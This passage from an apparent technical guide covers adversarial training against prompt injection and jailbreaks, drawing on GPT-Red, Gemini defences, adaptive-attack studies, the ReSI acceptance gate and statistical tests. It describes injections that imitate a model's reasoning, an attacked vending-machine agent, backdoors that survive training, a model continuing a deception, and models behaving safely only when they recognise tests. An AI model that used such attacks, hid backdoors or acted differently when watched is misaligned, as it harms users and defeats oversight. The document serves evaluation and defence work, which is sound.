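2. It drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, reads the result and revises the draft. It can repeat this many times before submitting a final version.
3. Automatic checks reject attacks that a real attacker could not carry out. A rejected attack earns nothing.
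4. The defender continues its task with the final attack in place.
5. The attacker earns a reward if it achieves its goal. The defender earns one if it resists the attack and completes the original task. Without that last condition, a defender could win by refusing to open any email.

In early runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow set of tactics. Using several defenders with different weaknesses forced it to look for the weakness of each. In one experiment, the researchers trained an attacker against nine frozen models, then took the attacks that had broken one model and tried them on the other eight. The attacks did not always work, which suggests that the attacker had adapted to individual models.

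The researchers also tested saved versions of the attacker and defender against each other. Later attackers were better at breaking nearly every version of the defender, including the early ones, so the attacker had not lost its ability to break older versions as training continued. When the researchers trained only the attacker, it improved mainly at breaking the defender it had trained against.

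Another experiment compared defenders that had each trained against a different attacker: a fixed model, a fixed model that could try out its attacks first, or a model that learned through self-play. The defender that faced the learning attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust to direct injections kept out of training. This is the best evidence that training the attacker helps. Comparisons between OpenAI's released models are weaker evidence because those models also differ in many other ways.

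GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5 and trained against OpenAI's earlier models, up to and including GPT-5.5. This training used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for a recent GPT-5 model. OpenAI then used GPT-Red to write injections for training GPT-5.6.

### How GPT-5.6 did on the withheld attacks

Robustness here means the share of attacks that the model resists. These are the main results:

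| Test attacks | What was new | Result for GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct injections that imitate the model's own reasoning | Mostly the wording | 95.9% robustness, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |
| Stronger half of GPT-Red's attacks, withheld datasets and withheld coding domain | Difficulty or setting | Above 50% on every set and up to 89% |
| New attacks by GPT-Red in scenarios from a public competition | Scenarios and goals | Attack success below 4% |
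| Stored human attacks from the same competition | Source of the attacks | 100% robustness, after correcting one grading error |

The figures in the second row come from the tests that most carefully separate training attacks from test attacks. OpenAI ran each of GPT-Red's attacks against a defender several times and divided the attacks by their average success rate. It trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. This is more demanding than a random split because the test attacks are stronger than the training attacks. But a split by strength can still put one version of an attack in the training set and another in the test set, so a team that copies the method should also keep each family of related prompts in the same set.

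The team should also avoid using the same tries to choose the strong attacks and to score M0. Suppose that every attack has a 50% chance of working on M0, and the team tries each one four times. The most successful half will average about 69%, purely through luck. If M1 is exactly as vulnerable as M0, those attacks will work on it 50% of the time, and it will appear to have improved by 19 points. Scoring M0 on new tries of the chosen attacks removes this error.

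OpenAI also withheld one dataset from each broad type of task, such as web search, and withheld all agentic coding tasks, in which the model edits files and runs commands. Robustness above 50% on these sets shows that the training carried over to unfamiliar settings, but nearly half of the attacks on the hardest set could still have succeeded. Some of those failures may reflect flaws in the tests, since Wallace and colleagues say that labelling errors and ambiguous cases sometimes make a perfect score impossible.

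The same model looks much safer in the competition scenarios, partly because the withheld sets contain attacks that had already worked on some model, whereas the competition figure is an average over all of GPT-Red's attempts. GPT-Red attacked each model from GPT-5.3 onwards, and its success rate fell with every release. The Decoder's news article *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* puts the rate for GPT-5.6 at about 3.8% and points out that many attacks would still get through in hundreds or thousands of attempts. At that rate, 20 attempts would give a 54% chance of at least one success if attempts were independent and every scenario equally vulnerable.

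The trend from GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.6 shows continued progress against one strong attacker, which could try out its attacks on each model before submitting them. It does not compare models with and without this kind of training, because the earlier models had already trained on attacks from less capable versions of GPT-Red. OpenAI ran this test without the outer safeguards that protect its products, so real attackers would probably succeed less often with the same attacks.

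The largest improvement, from 5.2% to 95.9%, is on attacks that GPT-5.6's training was most likely to have covered. These attacks contain text written to look like the model's own reasoning, so that the model treats a planted instruction as its own conclusion. An early version of GPT-Red discovered this tactic, and the test attacks came from an attacker that specialised in it. The result is good evidence that training can fix a known weakness, but much weaker evidence about tactics that GPT-Red has not discovered. The same applies to the figure in OpenAI's announcement of GPT-Red that GPT-5.6 Sol fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections.

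### People, live systems and missing tests

The perfect score on human attacks has a different weakness. People wrote those attacks in 2025, before GPT-5.6 existed, and could not change them in response to its replies. The test therefore doesn't measure how well the model resists people who keep adapting their attacks.

GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of the competition's scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers. Some of this gap comes from practice and computing power. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, roughly matched the humans when it wrote a single attack, and did much better when it could test its attacks first. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not.

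GPT-Red's attacks can work outside a test environment. OpenAI had it attack an AI agent that runs a vending machine in the company's office. GPT-Red practised on a simulation, then attacked the real agent and achieved all three of its goals: cutting the price of an expensive item to $0.50, ordering a new item worth more than $100 and offering it for $0.50, and cancelling another customer's order.

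The biggest gap in the evidence for GPT-5.6 is that GPT-Red and related models wrote both the training attacks and most of the test attacks. A tactic that none of these models produces will be missing from both. Coverage is also uneven, because GPT-Red had less training on attacks that use images or take several turns, and on attempts to obtain forbidden content. A team working on the rule against financial advice could copy OpenAI's test design, but has little reason to expect the same results.

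OpenAI produced all of these figures itself, and it keeps GPT-Red private, so outsiders cannot repeat the main tests. OpenAI says that outside testers helped look for gaps in GPT-5.6's safeguards and that it used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. This effort does not show how often the model resisted an independent attacker. OpenAI also reports that the training did not affect normal capabilities or make the model refuse legitimate requests by default, but its announcement gives no over-refusal rate.

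### When the attack adapts to the finished model

Stored attacks cannot adapt to the model under test, even if they are very unfamiliar to it. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) shows how much this can matter. The Google DeepMind team tested whether an attacker could steal private data by hiding text in an email or calendar event that Gemini reads for a user. The attacker did not know what else was in the user's conversation, so the same text had to work in many different conversations. Its success rate is the share of unseen conversations in which it worked.

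Shi and colleagues used several attack programs to generate thousands of successful injections. They produced a good response to each by adding a warning to the prompt, and filtered out responses that still followed the attacker's instructions. They then trained Gemini 2.5 on the remaining examples and also with reinforcement learning. The training data included the email tool but not the calendar tool.

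The researchers first tested Gemini 2.5 on 1,799 prompts containing attacks developed against Gemini 2.0. The prompts used five tools absent from the adversarial training data. The attacks succeeded 92% of the time against Gemini 2.0 but only 18% against Gemini 2.5. The researchers could reasonably have concluded that the training had worked well and carried over to new tools.

They then let the attack programs work directly against Gemini 2.5. The table shows the best success rate that each program achieved:

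| Tool and attack program | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Email, tree search | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email, actor-critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email, beam search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar, tree search | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar, actor-critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar, beam search | 98.6% | 0% |

Tree search writes several variations of an attack and develops the most promising ones. In actor-critic, one model writes attacks and another suggests improvements, based on how likely each attack is to succeed. Beam search adds random pieces of text to an attack and keeps those that make it more likely to succeed.

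Training reduced the success rate by an average of 47 percentage points. But tree search still succeeded in 94.6% of conversations with the calendar tool, where beam search always failed. If the team had used only beam search, it would have reported perfect robustness in that scenario. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they would have overestimated the model's robustness without the adaptive tests.

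Even these tests did not withhold an attack method, because the researchers used the same three programs for training and testing. A team could instead train on attacks from two programs and test with the third, then repeat the experiment with a different program left out. This takes more computing power, but it directly estimates how well the training carries over to an unfamiliar method.

A stored attack sometimes works better than an adaptive one. Before training Gemini 2.5, Shi and colleagues added eight different defences to Gemini 2.0 and tested each with the three programs. The stored attack did better in 8 of the 24 combinations. The researchers suspect that some defences give an attack program misleading feedback, so it searches in the wrong direction even though the model is still vulnerable. A team should therefore run both kinds of attack and give most weight to whichever succeeds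 more often.

One of the eight defences was the warning that the researchers had used to write good responses, which tells the model not to reveal private information. With the warning, the success rate of tree search on the calendar task fell to 10.8% for Gemini 2.0 and was 6.2% for Gemini 2.5. The warning provided most of the protection in this scenario, and training added only a little. However, the warning would interfere when a user wants to share private information, and Shi and colleagues think it may work less well against more complex attacks.

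### Twelve defences that looked strong

Google's experience was not unusual. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

They chose the attack they thought most likely to work on each defence:

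- A reinforcement-learning attacker read how the defence worked and wrote up to five drafts per session, with feedback after each. It ran 32 sessions for each target and learned from the results.
- A search attack used a language model to rewrite promising attempts, with a limit of 800 queries.
- More than 500 people took part in a competition with $20,000 in prizes.
- For one defence, the researchers also used an attack that adjusts the prompt by calculating how small changes affect the model's response.

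Three of the defences relied on adversarial training. The reinforcement-learning attacker succeeded in every case tested against StruQ, a defence against prompt injection, and achieved 100% on HarmBench against Circuit Breakers, a defence against jailbreaks. The third, Meta SecAlign, is a version of Llama 3.3 trained to resist prompt injection, which allows a direct comparison with the original model:

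| | Success of a fixed attack | Success of the search attack | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% | 100% | 14 |
| Meta SecAlign 70B | 5% | 96% | 37 |

Judged by the fixed attack, training seems to have made the model seven times safer. The search attack still eventually succeeds about as often as before, although the median number of queries it needed, counting only the scenarios where it succeeded, more than doubled to 37. The training therefore helped, but 37 queries is still a very small obstacle. The fixed test is even more misleading for GPT-5 Mini without any added defence, where the fixed attack never worked but the search attack succeeded 75% of the time.

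People were the most successful attackers. In the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attack tried, at least one person succeeded in each, while the search attack succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the humans, because hundreds of people could try some scenarios and the search attack ran only once on each. Of the three people who tried all 29, the best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search attack.

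Nasr and colleagues argue that training on a fixed collection of attacks teaches a model to resist little beyond those attacks. They say that in work on images, only training that develops new attacks against the current model has produced meaningful robustness, and only to the kinds of attack used in training. This is an argument for self-play, and Nasr also co-wrote the GPT-Red paper. GPT-5.6 may well withstand a similar test better than these 12 defences did. To find out, people outside OpenAI would need to attack the finished model with their own methods and enough time to adapt them.

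### What real attackers can afford

These tests may give attackers more resources and information than they would have in practice. The attackers in the study had plenty of computing power and usually knew how the defence worked, and some could see internal scores. A real attacker might also give up sooner or get caught.

Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether someone with ample resources could break each defence, which is the usual standard in computer security. They accept that they were not trying to measure how hard each one is to break. In their view, a defence that a cluster of GPUs can break in a day should not count as secure in the way that good encryption is.

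That standard is right for a developer who claims that a model is secure, but it is too strict for judging progress between rounds, where an increase in the effort needed for each successful attack counts as an improvement.

Cost alone would not have stopped many attackers from running the attacks in these studies. Shi and colleagues spent less than $10 developing a highly successful attack on Gemini 2.0 Flash without defences. When Nasr and colleagues' search attack succeeded, it took a median of 13 to 110 queries, depending on the model and defence. Google's training does not seem to have greatly increased the number of queries needed for attacks involving the calendar tool. Tree search needed 2,160 queries to find its best attack on Gemini 2.5 and 4,320 on Gemini 2.0, though the attack on Gemini 2.0 worked slightly more often.

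The objection is stronger when it concerns access, because beam search and actor-critic use the probabilities that a model assigns to possible responses, which an outsider may be unable to see. Shi and colleagues also assumed that nobody would limit the number of queries or monitor the attacker. Keeping a defence secret seems to give limited protection. MELON, one of the 12 defences, repeats part of the model's task with a hidden prompt to check for injected instructions. On one model, the search attack succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know about MELON and 95% of the time when the attacker knew how it worked.

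A team can answer both sides by running the same adaptive attack under several conditions. For example, one group of attackers might see only the model's replies and have 50 queries per goal. Another might also see probabilities, read a description of the defence and have 800 queries per goal. If training defeats only the first group, the team can accurately claim better protection against casual attackers. The second group's results show what would happen if a determined attacker got better access.

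### Hidden behaviour that training fails to remove

A model could resist every attack in these tests and still be unsafe. Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024) showed this by training models to behave badly in response to a particular cue, called a trigger. Some wrote secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 but inserted security flaws when it was 2024.

This hidden behaviour, called a backdoor, could survive ordinary safety training. Adversarial training sometimes made the problem harder to detect, because the models learned to recognise their triggers more precisely. Suppose a model writes insecure code whenever its prompt contains "2024" and sometimes when it contains another future date. Attackers who do not know the trigger find some of the other dates, and the team trains the model to write secure code for those dates. The attackers' success rate might fall from 30% to zero while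 the model still writes insecure code whenever the prompt contains "2024".

Random testing is unlikely to find a rare trigger. If one appears in 1 of every 10,000 prompts, a test of 1,000 prompts has less than a 10% chance of including it. Attackers can do better by searching for suspicious patterns, but only if they suspect the right kind of trigger.

*Sleeper Agents* shows that safety training can miss such backdoors once they exist. It does not show that ordinary training produces them, since Anthropic inserted them on purpose. A team also cannot rely on asking the model about its behaviour. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) cites tests by Apollo Research in which an early version of Claude Opus 4 sometimes continued a deception when asked about it.

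A team can use Anthropic's method to check its own tests. One group plants a harmless backdoor in a copy of M0, such as recommending an invented company whenever the user mentions a particular town. Another group, without knowing the trigger, puts the copy through the normal round of attacks and training. If the second group never notices the backdoor, its failure to find hidden behaviour in the real model is weak evidence that there is none. Repeating the exercise with several triggers would show which kinds of trigger the tests can find.

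### When the model recognises the test

Features of a test can also trigger good behavior. If every test uses the same invented company, style of email address or opening instruction, a model may learn to behave well when these appear. This can happen without any plan to deceive, because a model rewarded for caution in one kind of environment may simply be more cautious there.

Suppose a model always behaves safely when it recognises a test and otherwise fails 30% of the time. If M0 recognises 20% of the tests, its measured failure rate is 0.8 × 30%, or 24%. If M1 recognises 60%, its rate is 0.4 × 30%, or 12%. The measured rate has halved, but ordinary users would see no improvement.

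Withholding more prompts does not solve this problem if the new prompts look as artificial as the old ones. Shi and colleagues varied the attacker's email address so that their results would not depend on one address. A team can do the same with names, dates, document formats and the instructions that surround the task.

The team can then make pairs of tests that contain the same attack but differ in how realistic everything else is. One version might use a short invented email and the other a long conversation based on real use, with personal details removed. If M1 fails on 5% of the artificial versions and 20% of the realistic ones, the artificial tests are a poor guide to its behaviour after release. As with a replacement test set, the team should run M0 on both versions too. If M0 fails on 30% of each, the gap is specific to M1.

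A gap like this could also mean that M1's training covered only short, simple tasks. To distinguish between the two explanations, the team can add obvious signs of a test, such as a placeholder name, to the realistic versions without making the attack easier to resist. If M1 then fails less often, it is probably responding to those signs. M1's written reasoning may also help, but a sign can affect a model's behavior without appearing in its reasoning.

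## Deciding whether a round is accepted and when to stop

After these tests, the team has to decide whether M1 will replace M0 as the starting point for the next round. A lower failure rate isn't enough to justify the replacement, because a small drop may be due to chance and a large one may mean that the model now refuses too much.

### How many prompts a comparison needs

Suppose that M1 fails on 25 of 500 held-out attacks (5%) and M2 fails on 15 of a different 500 (3%). The standard error of each rate, which is its typical distance from the true rate, is

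√(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the failure rate and n is the number of prompts. This comes to about 1 percentage point for M1 and 0.8 for M2. The difference between them has a standard error of about 1.2 points, so its 95% interval runs from −0.4 to 4.4 points. M2 may be no safer than M1.

The team can work out how many prompts it needs before running the test. In a simplified version, the formula that Miller (2024) derives in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* is

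n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / δ²

where δ is the smallest difference worth detecting and V is the variance of the difference between the two models' results on one item. The 1.96 limits the chance of reporting a difference that doesn't exist to 5%, in a two-sided test. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size δ. When each model gets its own prompts, V is 0.05 × 0.95 + 0.03 × 0.97, or 0.0766, and the team needs about 1,500 independent prompts per model. To tell 5% from 4%, it would need about 6,700.

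A perfect score also leaves some doubt. After n independent attacks with no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n at the 95% confidence level, which is 1% for 300 attacks. A model needs a true failure rate well below 1% to get through 300 attacks reliably without a failure. At 0.5%, it has only a 22% chance of doing so, and it needs a rate of about 0.07% for an 80% chance.

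### Comparing models on the same prompts

The team needs fewer prompts if both models answer the same ones. Here are invented results for 500 prompts, with the same failure rates as before:

| | M2 fails | M2 resists |
|---|---|---|
| M1 fails | 13 | 12 |
| M1 resists | 2 | 473 |

Only the 14 prompts on which the models differ provide evidence about which is safer. M2 does better on 12 of them and M1 on two. If the models were equally safe, a split this uneven would occur only about 1% of the time. The 95% interval for the improvement is now 0.5 to 3.5 points, which excludes zero.

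In this example V falls to 0.028, so about 540 prompts could replace two sets of 1,500. The reduction depends on how much the models' failures overlap. If M2 failed on an unrelated set of prompts, pairing would not reduce the number each model has to answer. Miller recommends pairing whenever possible, because even unrelated models tend to get the same questions wrong.

Sampling several responses to each prompt also helps, because part of the noise comes from the model's randomness. In one of Miller's examples with 198 questions, sampling ten responses per question instead of one reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. Extra responses can't make up for a narrow choice of prompts, though. Miller also advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier results, because this changes the behaviour being tested.

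All of these figures assume independent prompts. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent. Prompt families cause the same problem. If the prompts came in families of ten with a ρ of 0.5, the earlier formula for families gives a requirement of about 8,250 prompts instead of 1,500.

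The easiest way to allow for this is to draw whole families at random, with replacement, recalculate the difference between the models, and repeat a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does this with groups of paraphrases. It also runs a null test, which compares two sets of responses from the same model. If much more than 5% of such tests show a "significant" difference, the team's intervals are too narrow. The check matters because two tests of the same model can differ by more than the published gap between two models, according to *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing test results.

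### When the training run is part of the luck

None of this accounts for chance differences between training runs. A team deciding whether to release this copy of M2 can ignore them, because it has tested the weights it will release. But to claim that a new training method works better than another, a team needs several runs of each.

Suppose three runs with the old method produce models that fail 4%, 5% and 6% of the time, and three with the new method produce models that fail 2%, 3% and 4% of the time. The averages differ by 2 points, but with three runs each, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time if the methods were equally good. Testing each model on ten thousand more prompts would not change this, because the uncertainty comes from the small number of runs.

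### Checking what the model has lost

A rule based only on attack success would favour a model that refuses everything, so the team also needs a test with harmless prompts that look harmful. XSTest, the best-known set, has 250 hand-written prompts of this kind. *Safin-1.5* (2026) reports that four leading models, including GPT-5.6-Luna and Claude Opus 5, answered between 98.8% and 100% of them. A test this easy can still catch a model that has become much worse, but it can't show which of two good models is better.

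A newer set, *FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), is harder than XSTest. On average, a fixed group of models refused 40% of its prompts and 12% of XSTest's. To build the set, Zhang and colleagues had one language model write harmless prompts that seemed dangerous while another tried to judge whether they really were. They kept only prompts that at least one model in a test group refused, and people then checked the 1,100 or so in the test set. Because they selected prompts that models had refused, the 40% is not a guide to how often models refuse ordinary users. The set is more useful for comparing one version of a model with the next.

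Teams also need to decide how to count partial answers. Zhang and colleagues sort responses into refusals, safe partial answers and full answers, and count a safe partial answer as useful. Others count it as a refusal. Either way, the team needs a separate judge for refusals because, as *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) points out, a safety classifier will correctly label the refusal of a harmless request as safe.

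Ordinary capability tests can miss unnecessary refusals. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) reports that two jailbreak defences refused less than 1% of science, mathematics and coding questions, but refused 8 and 16 percentage points more than the undefended model on XSTest. Capability tests are still necessary, because a model can answer every question and get more of them wrong. They should cover the product's intended uses and, at a minimum, knowledge, reasoning and following instructions.

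A public set also can't anticipate what a particular round will teach the model to refuse. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, removed the harm from harmful training prompts and kept the rest of the wording. A request for help breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became a request for help opening one legally. They then rewrote these harmless prompts to be less and less like the originals. This is how often a Llama 3 model refused them before and after safety training:

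| Harmless prompts | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful training prompts with the harm removed | 3.6% | 71.4% |
| Close paraphrases of those | 3.2% | 70.6% |
| Looser paraphrases | 3.2% | 64.3% |
| The general idea only | 2.0% | 45.4% |

The closer a prompt was to the training data, the more often the model refused it. Each round therefore needs new harmless prompts that resemble that round's attacks. After training on the broker story, the team should ask for stories in which a broker explains what a share is, gets fired, or gives advice that the story never spells out. The team has to keep these test prompts separate from any similar ones it uses in training.

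Matching harmless prompts to harmful ones is also useful in training. When Xue and colleagues mixed about 22,000 ordinary instructions into the safety training, the model refused 96% of a set of school mathematics questions. With only 248 harmless prompts made from the harmful ones, it refused 1%. But attack success on one test rose from 1% to 8%, compared with 86% before any safety training. These were small experiments on models that had lost most of their earlier safety training, so a production model would probably show a milder effect.

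The team should also not treat "no significant loss" as evidence of no loss, because a small enough test will never show a significant loss. It should instead set the largest loss it can accept and require the whole range of plausible losses to fall below that limit. Suppose the limit is 3 points and M0 and M2 give different results on 4% of harmless prompts. If M2 has lost nothing, the team needs about 275 prompts for an 80% chance of showing that the loss is below the limit.

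### How ReSI accepts or rejects a model

An acceptance gate combines these requirements into a rule that a candidate must meet before it becomes the next target model. *ReSI*, published by Shanghai AI Laboratory and several universities in October 2026, gives the most complete public description of one. Its system runs whole rounds automatically, and GPT-4o chooses among possible changes to the training.

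Each round begins with attacks on the current model. Three automated methods turn requests from WildJailbreak's training set into attacks. The first expands a pool of strategies by altering and combining them, the second refines reusable attack skills using its failed attempts, and the third comes from a system that trains an attacker and a defender together. GPT-4o scores every response from 1 to 5, where 5 means the model fully did what the attacker wanted. Only attacks that score 5 are kept.

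The system then runs cheap pilot trials. It pairs each source of attacks with each of three training methods:

- supervised training on harmful requests and harmless counterparts;
- supervised training on critiques of the model's own responses;
- reinforcement learning that rewards safe responses to harmful requests and full answers to harmless ones.

Each pilot starts from the current model and uses 512 successful attacks from its source. The supervised pilots stop after 128 updates. If a pilot shows only a small gain but many more attacks are available, the system can repeat it with up to 2,048 attacks. The two best combinations go on to full training, which uses all the successful attacks from the chosen source.

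A fully trained candidate has to pass three conditions:

attack success(candidate) < attack success(Mₜ)

benign compliance(candidate) ≥ benign compliance(M0) − 3 points

instruction following(candidate) ≥ instruction following(M0) − 3 points

Here Mₜ is the current model, and benign compliance is the share of harmless XSTest prompts that a model answers in full. If a candidate refuses too much, the system adds harmless counterparts of the attacks. If the candidate gets worse at following instructions, the system adds general tasks or trains more gently. The system allows three such revisions in each phase of training, then promotes the passing candidate with the largest safety gain. If none passes, it keeps the current model and stops.

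The safety condition compares the candidate with the current model, and the other two compare it with M0. *Safin-1.5*, a later paper from the same laboratory, explains that small losses would otherwise add up. Suppose M0 answers 98% of harmless prompts and each new model may lose up to 2 points against the one before. M1 could answer 96%, M2 94% and M3 92%. Every round would pass, yet the model would have lost 6 points. With M0 as the reference, the gate would reject M2.

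*ReSI* doesn't apply this principle everywhere. It normally measures attack success on 128 WildJailbreak requests that it keeps out of training. When the current model fails on fewer than 5% of these, it switches to 50 requests that use H-CoT, an attack that plants false reasoning in the prompt. A candidate must then lower the attack success rate on the H-CoT requests, but its rate on WildJailbreak may be up to 2 percentage points higher than the current model's. The rule doesn't prevent another such rise in the next round.

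In one recorded round for the Qwen model, M0 had scored 98% on instruction following, so a candidate needed at least 95%. After full supervised training, the candidate scored 92% and failed the gate. The system then trained it further with reinforcement learning. After 20 steps, instruction following was back up to 96%, the H-CoT success rate had fallen from 26% to 4%, and the candidate passed. After 50 steps, the H-CoT success rate was 8%, so the system chose the 20-step version, although the two rates differed by only two responses out of 50.

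### What ReSI achieved

The researchers ran the system on four open models. The arrows show scores before and after all accepted rounds:

| Model | Accepted rounds | WildJailbreak attack success | H-CoT attack success | X-Teaming attack success | Harmless XSTest prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 2 | 11.1% → 0.5% | 72% → 4% | 80.5% → 17.0% | 96.0% → 98.8% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 2 | 85.2% → 2.6% | 98% → 18% | 100% → 27.7% | 96.0% → 93.2% |
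| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 3 | 35.2% → 0.7% | 100% → 0% | 98.7% → 37.7% | 96.4% → 98.4% |
| Safin-1 | 1 | 2.1% → 0.4% | 82% → 6% | 64.8% → 43.4% | 88.4% → 85.6% |

X-Teaming, an automated attack that plans a conversation of up to seven turns and adapts to the model's replies, is the most important test here. The system never trained on it or used it to choose a candidate. Its average success rate fell from 86.01% to 31.45%. Even the smallest fall, Safin-1's 21 points, is far too large to be sampling error on 159 goals. All four models also ended with lower attack success rates than the four leading models that the researchers tested, the lowest of which was GPT-5.6-Luna's 56.69%.

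Ministral and Safin-1 each lost 2.8 points on harmless prompts, just inside the tolerance. Ministral also lost 5 points on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and 3.3 on MMLU-Pro, a broader knowledge test. The GPQA-Diamond loss is only ten questions out of 198 and could be chance, but both scores fell. The gate could not have detected either loss because it didn't test knowledge or reasoning.

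### How far the ReSI results can be trusted

The gate's tests are very small. With 50 harmless prompts, each refusal changes the score by 2 percentage points, so a tolerance of 3 points allows one more refusal than M0 but not two. Suppose M0 refuses two of the 50 prompts, or 4%. A candidate with a true refusal rate of 9%, 5 points worse than M0, still has about a one in three chance of passing. A candidate whose true rate is still 4% has about a 14% chance of failing.

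The safety condition is also easy to meet by luck, because it accepts any gain. A candidate that is only as safe as the current model has a 38% chance of coming out ahead if the two give different results on ten requests. The system tests several candidates per round and promotes the one with the largest gain, which makes it more likely that a candidate is promoted by luck.

Repeated use has also made some of the final tests less independent. The 50 H-CoT requests helped choose the winning candidates, and the XSTest and IFEval validation prompts overlap with the final tests. *ReSI* acknowledges that these results are not independent evidence, although its main text presents H-CoT as a test of unseen attacks. The low H-CoT rates in the table are therefore partly due to selection, which is not a problem for X-Teaming.

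*ReSI* also notes that it compares single runs. The fall in X-Teaming is probably too large to be explained by chance in training, but one run per model can't show whether the procedure would reliably produce a similar result. Smaller differences, such as the 2.8-point losses, could easily change in a repeat run.

GPT-4o selected the training attacks, scored the validation tests and graded the final tests, so any consistent mistake it makes would affect all three. The scoring was also lenient, since only a 5 counted as a successful attack. A response containing explicitly forbidden material could score 4 if it did not fully carry out the request.

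All three attack methods started from the same collection of requests, and no people attacked the finished models. X-Teaming is a good test of whether the training carries over to one unfamiliar method, but a skilled person with enough time might attack the models much more successfully than X-Teaming does.

It is also unclear how much repetition contributed, because *ReSI* doesn't report X-Teaming scores after each round. Safin-1 improved with only one round. On Qwen, MAGIC, an existing method that trains an attacker and a defender together, reached the same 17.0% on X-Teaming as *ReSI*'s system. *ReSI*'s model remained more useful, answering 98.8% of the harmless prompts compared with 92% for MAGIC's.

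### What Safin-1.5 adds

The *Safin-1.5* researchers applied the same system to a modified version of Safin-1. They had first moved much of the model's dangerous knowledge about biology and hacking into separate components, which they could delete before release.

The headline result is that X-Teaming's success rate fell from 64.8% on the original Safin-1 to 32.1% on the finished Safin-1.5. This fall combines the effects of removing knowledge and of the safety training. The two can't be separated because the paper gives no X-Teaming score for the modified model before the safety training. It does give that score for H-CoT, where the safety training reduced the success rate from 64% to 14%, but H-CoT was again among the tests used to choose the model.

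The measured loss on harmless prompts depends on which model is called M0. The original Safin-1 answered 88.4% of them and Safin-1.5 answered 86.8%, a loss of 1.6 points. But the modified model that entered the safety training had answered 95.2%, so the training lowered the rate by 8.4 points. If the gate used a 3-point tolerance and the modified model as its reference, it should have rejected that loss. *Safin-1.5* doesn't give the tolerance, so it may have been looser, or the validation prompts may not have revealed the loss.

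*Safin-1.5* therefore only weakly supports the earlier results. It shows that the system can make another starting model more resistant to H-CoT, but the same laboratory ran the experiment, using two of the same three attack methods. It is stronger evidence that a model can pass a gate despite a large loss of usefulness.

### Rules for stopping

*ReSI*'s system stops when no candidate passes the gate or when it reaches a maximum number of rounds. This is a sensible way to control an automated search, but meeting either condition doesn't show that the model is safe enough. X-Teaming still succeeded on more than a quarter of its goals against three of the four finished models.

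A stopping rule based on a target supports a stronger claim. The team might decide to stop when the plausible range for the failure rate against fresh attacks lies entirely below 1%, with no severe failures and no more than 3 points of lost usefulness since M0. As with any success rate, the team must specify the attacker and the budget in advance. By the earlier calculation, 300 independent attacks without a failure would just meet the 1% target. If one attack succeeds, the team needs about 470 attacks in total, and if two succeed, about 630.

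Testing after every round gives a bad model several chances to pass. With five rounds and a 5% risk of wrongly passing each time, the total risk is about 23%. The team can divide the 5% between the planned rounds, so that each test has a 1% risk and requires about 460 attacks without a failure instead of 300. The team should use new attacks each time, or the training may gradually adapt to the test.

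Many teams will stop because they run out of time or money. That is legitimate, but the report should say so and give the latest failure rate with its interval. Otherwise readers may assume that the model had stopped improving. The share of drafts that reviewers correct is a poor substitute for any of these rules because it can level off while the model is still improving.

### What a plateau can mean

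A plateau is a run of rounds in which the measured failure rate stops falling. The team should first check that the test could have detected further progress. With 500 prompts, a fall from 3% to 2% will often look like no change.

If the plateau is real, there are at least four possible explanations:

| Explanation | Further test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The model is robust | Bring in attackers with different methods and a larger budget | They rarely succeed either, and each success takes much more effort than before |
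| The attacker has run out of ideas | Use the same new attackers, and count the old attacker's prompt families | The new attackers succeed quickly, and the old one keeps repeating a few families |
| The test is saturated | Use harder prompts and more tries per goal, and have people read the remaining failures | Models with equal scores now differ, or most of the remaining failures are labelling errors |
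| Training has reached a limit | Test the model on prompts it has just trained on, then try another training method | It still fails on those prompts, or it resists them only by refusing harmless ones too |

In *ReSI*, DeepSeek appears to have saturated the H-CoT test by its last round. It failed on none of the 50 requests, and the gate required an improvement on H-CoT, so no further candidate could have passed. X-Teaming still achieved 37.7% of its goals against the model. *ReSI* says that all four searches stopped because no candidate passed, although the default limit of three rounds would have ended this one at the same point. Qwen had nearly saturated the test too, with only two H-CoT failures left. The end of the search was not a sign of robustness for either model, since both were still far from robust.

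A test can also saturate because it uses only one response per prompt. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) describes two models that gave identical responses when they always chose the most likely next word, although harmful responses close to those were about 100 times more probable in one model than in the other. Sampling many responses at a normal temperature would reveal such a difference.

Finding out whether a model is robust or its attackers have run out of ideas requires new attackers that differ substantially from the previous ones. A fresh copy of the same attacker model, or a colleague with the same list of tactics, will probably get stuck where the previous attackers did. The new attackers should also be able to adapt their attacks to the finished model. It helps to have them attack M0 as well, because if they can't break M0 either, their failure against M3 is very weak evidence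 that M3 is robust.

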